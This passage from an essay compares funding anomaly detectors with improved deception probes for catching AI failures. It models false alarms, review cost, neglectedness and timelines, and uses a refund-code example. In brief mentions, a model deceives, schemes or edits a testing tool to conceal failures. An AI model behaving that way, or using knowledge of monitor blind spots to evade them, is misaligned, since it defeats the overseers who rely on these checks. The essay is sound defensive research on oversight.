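So far, the model also omits false alarms. Suppose the probe and the detector each flag 1% of harmless reports. If their false alarms are unrelated, using both nearly doubles the number of harmless reports people have to review. With 100 failures in a million sessions, adding the detector would catch about seven more failures and raise about 9,900 more false alarms. At five minutes per alarm, each extra failure would take about 120 hours of review to find.

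If the team can't spare the time, it has to raise both thresholds to keep the combined false-alarm rate at 1%. Under the normal model used for live monitoring, when u is 30%, the best split allots the detector about a quarter of the false alarms. The detector then catches only 9% of failures, and the probe's catch rate on anticipated failures falls from 90% to 88%. Together they catch 67.4% of all failures, compared with 66% for the original probe alone.

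| Assumption | Gain from the detector when 30% of failures are unanticipated | Unanticipated share above which the detector is the better choice |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes are independent and extra review is free | 6.8 points | 14% |
| The detector overlaps with the probe as much as possible | 3.0 points | 33% |
| Mistakes are independent but review time is fixed | 1.4 points | About 45% |

The better probe gains 3.5 points in every row, so the detector gains more only in the first. The cost of review seems to matter at least as much as the share of unanticipated failures, but it gets much less attention in the debate.

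### Which numbers people disagree about

Jenner and Anthropic's case for anomaly detection holds only if a fairly large share of failures are unanticipated. A developer could roughly estimate this share by listing every kind of failure it expects, leaving the list unchanged for a year, and calculating what fraction of the failures it confirmed that year didn't fit the list. The estimate would probably be too low, since unanticipated failures are harder to find. It would also depend on how broadly the developer defined each kind. If the refund team's list included "concealing something", an edited testing tool would count as anticipated. But the probe would probably catch a smaller share of such a varied category, so lowering u this way would also lower the 90% catch rate.

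The assumed 20% catch rate for the detector is about what LOF's average score on Mistral implied in EleutherAI's results, but the detectors did far worse on some tasks. People who worry that a scheming model would deceive for its usual reasons should expect the detector to catch very few of those failures. If the detector still caught 20% of anticipated failures, it would have to catch about 8% of unanticipated ones to match the better probe.

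EleutherAI's decision may also reflect doubt that further research would produce a useful detector. If the team were certain to get the better probe, researching a detector worth 6.8 points would have the higher expected gain only if the research had more than about a 51% chance of success.

FAR.AI's deception team is trying to raise the probe's catch rate on unanticipated failures. In the model, raising that rate from 10% to about 33% would be worth as much as adding the detector, without a second stream of false alarms. But the team warns in *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* that probes may generalise less well than black-box monitors, which start with a language model's broad knowledge of the world.

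Experiments could narrow all of these disagreements, but others come down to values. If only 10% of failures were unanticipated but each did five times as much harm as an anticipated one, they would account for 36% of the harm. A team that counted harm instead of failures would then choose the detector under the model's original assumptions. How much harm unanticipated failures do is partly a factual question, but whether to accept more small failures in return for a lower chance of a disaster is a value judgment. So is whether one more detection is worth 120 hours of review. That much review would be absurd for a misleading report about refund code but easily justified for an attempt to sabotage a company's safety research.

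### Neglectedness

Jenner argued in 2024 that anomaly detection was highly neglected compared with interpretability. ARC was working mainly on theory, Redwood had published one benchmark, and EleutherAI had included one experiment in a paper mostly about something else. Members of Jenner's own group often worked part-time and could run only a fraction of the obvious experiments. A newcomer to such a small field can take on valuable work that nobody has started, but may add little in a crowded one.

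One way to express this is to assume that the benefit of research grows with the logarithm of the number of researchers, n. The constant k represents how promising the field is:

benefit = k × ln(n)

benefit of one more researcher ≈ k / n

If ten people worked on anomaly detection and 200 on probes (again, invented numbers), one more researcher would do more good in anomaly detection unless its k were less than a twentieth of the k for probes.

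But a field may be small because k is small. EleutherAI tried a wide range of methods before it stepped back. The underlying statistics are also well studied. Johnston and colleagues took many of their methods from the established field of outlier detection, and most of the formulas they applied to activations drew the same distinctions, so a researcher who contributed another formula would probably add little.

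Neglectedness is a better argument for the work those experiments left undone, such as harder tampering benchmarks and direct comparisons with deception probes. But FAR.AI's deception team says white-box methods in general are under-explored relative to their potential too, so a funder can't choose between detectors and probes on neglectedness alone. Jenner's count of researchers is also two years old, and Keenan and colleagues have since produced a substantially different method.

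### Short timelines

Some people think that dangerously capable AI may arrive within a few years, and on that view a method that takes too long to develop is worth little however good it eventually becomes. Suppose the better probe takes six months to build and the detector takes 24. If T is the number of months in which a monitor could still make a difference, the total benefits are:

better probe = 3.5 × (T − 6)

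detector = 6.8 × (T − 24)

The detector is the better choice only if T is more than about 43 months. Someone who expects the critical period to end sooner should fund the probe, even if they agree that the detector would catch nearly twice as many extra failures.

Defenders of anomaly detection can reply that 24 months is too pessimistic, since simple detectors already exist and Anthropic thinks they may be good enough to find cases for people to label. If the refund team got its detector working in nine months, the detector would become the better option after about a year. Short timelines might also increase the share of unanticipated failures, because developers would have less time to study each new model and label examples of what goes wrong.

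That reply supports trying out existing detectors, which is mostly engineering. It gives much weaker support to research into better ones, which may not produce results for years. People with long time horizons have a reason to fund that research, but they could also fund ARC's theory instead. Jenner saw this difficulty when he listed the reasons against his own proposal, and he answered that the field should pursue all of these approaches at once, but a funder with a fixed budget still has to decide how much to give each one.
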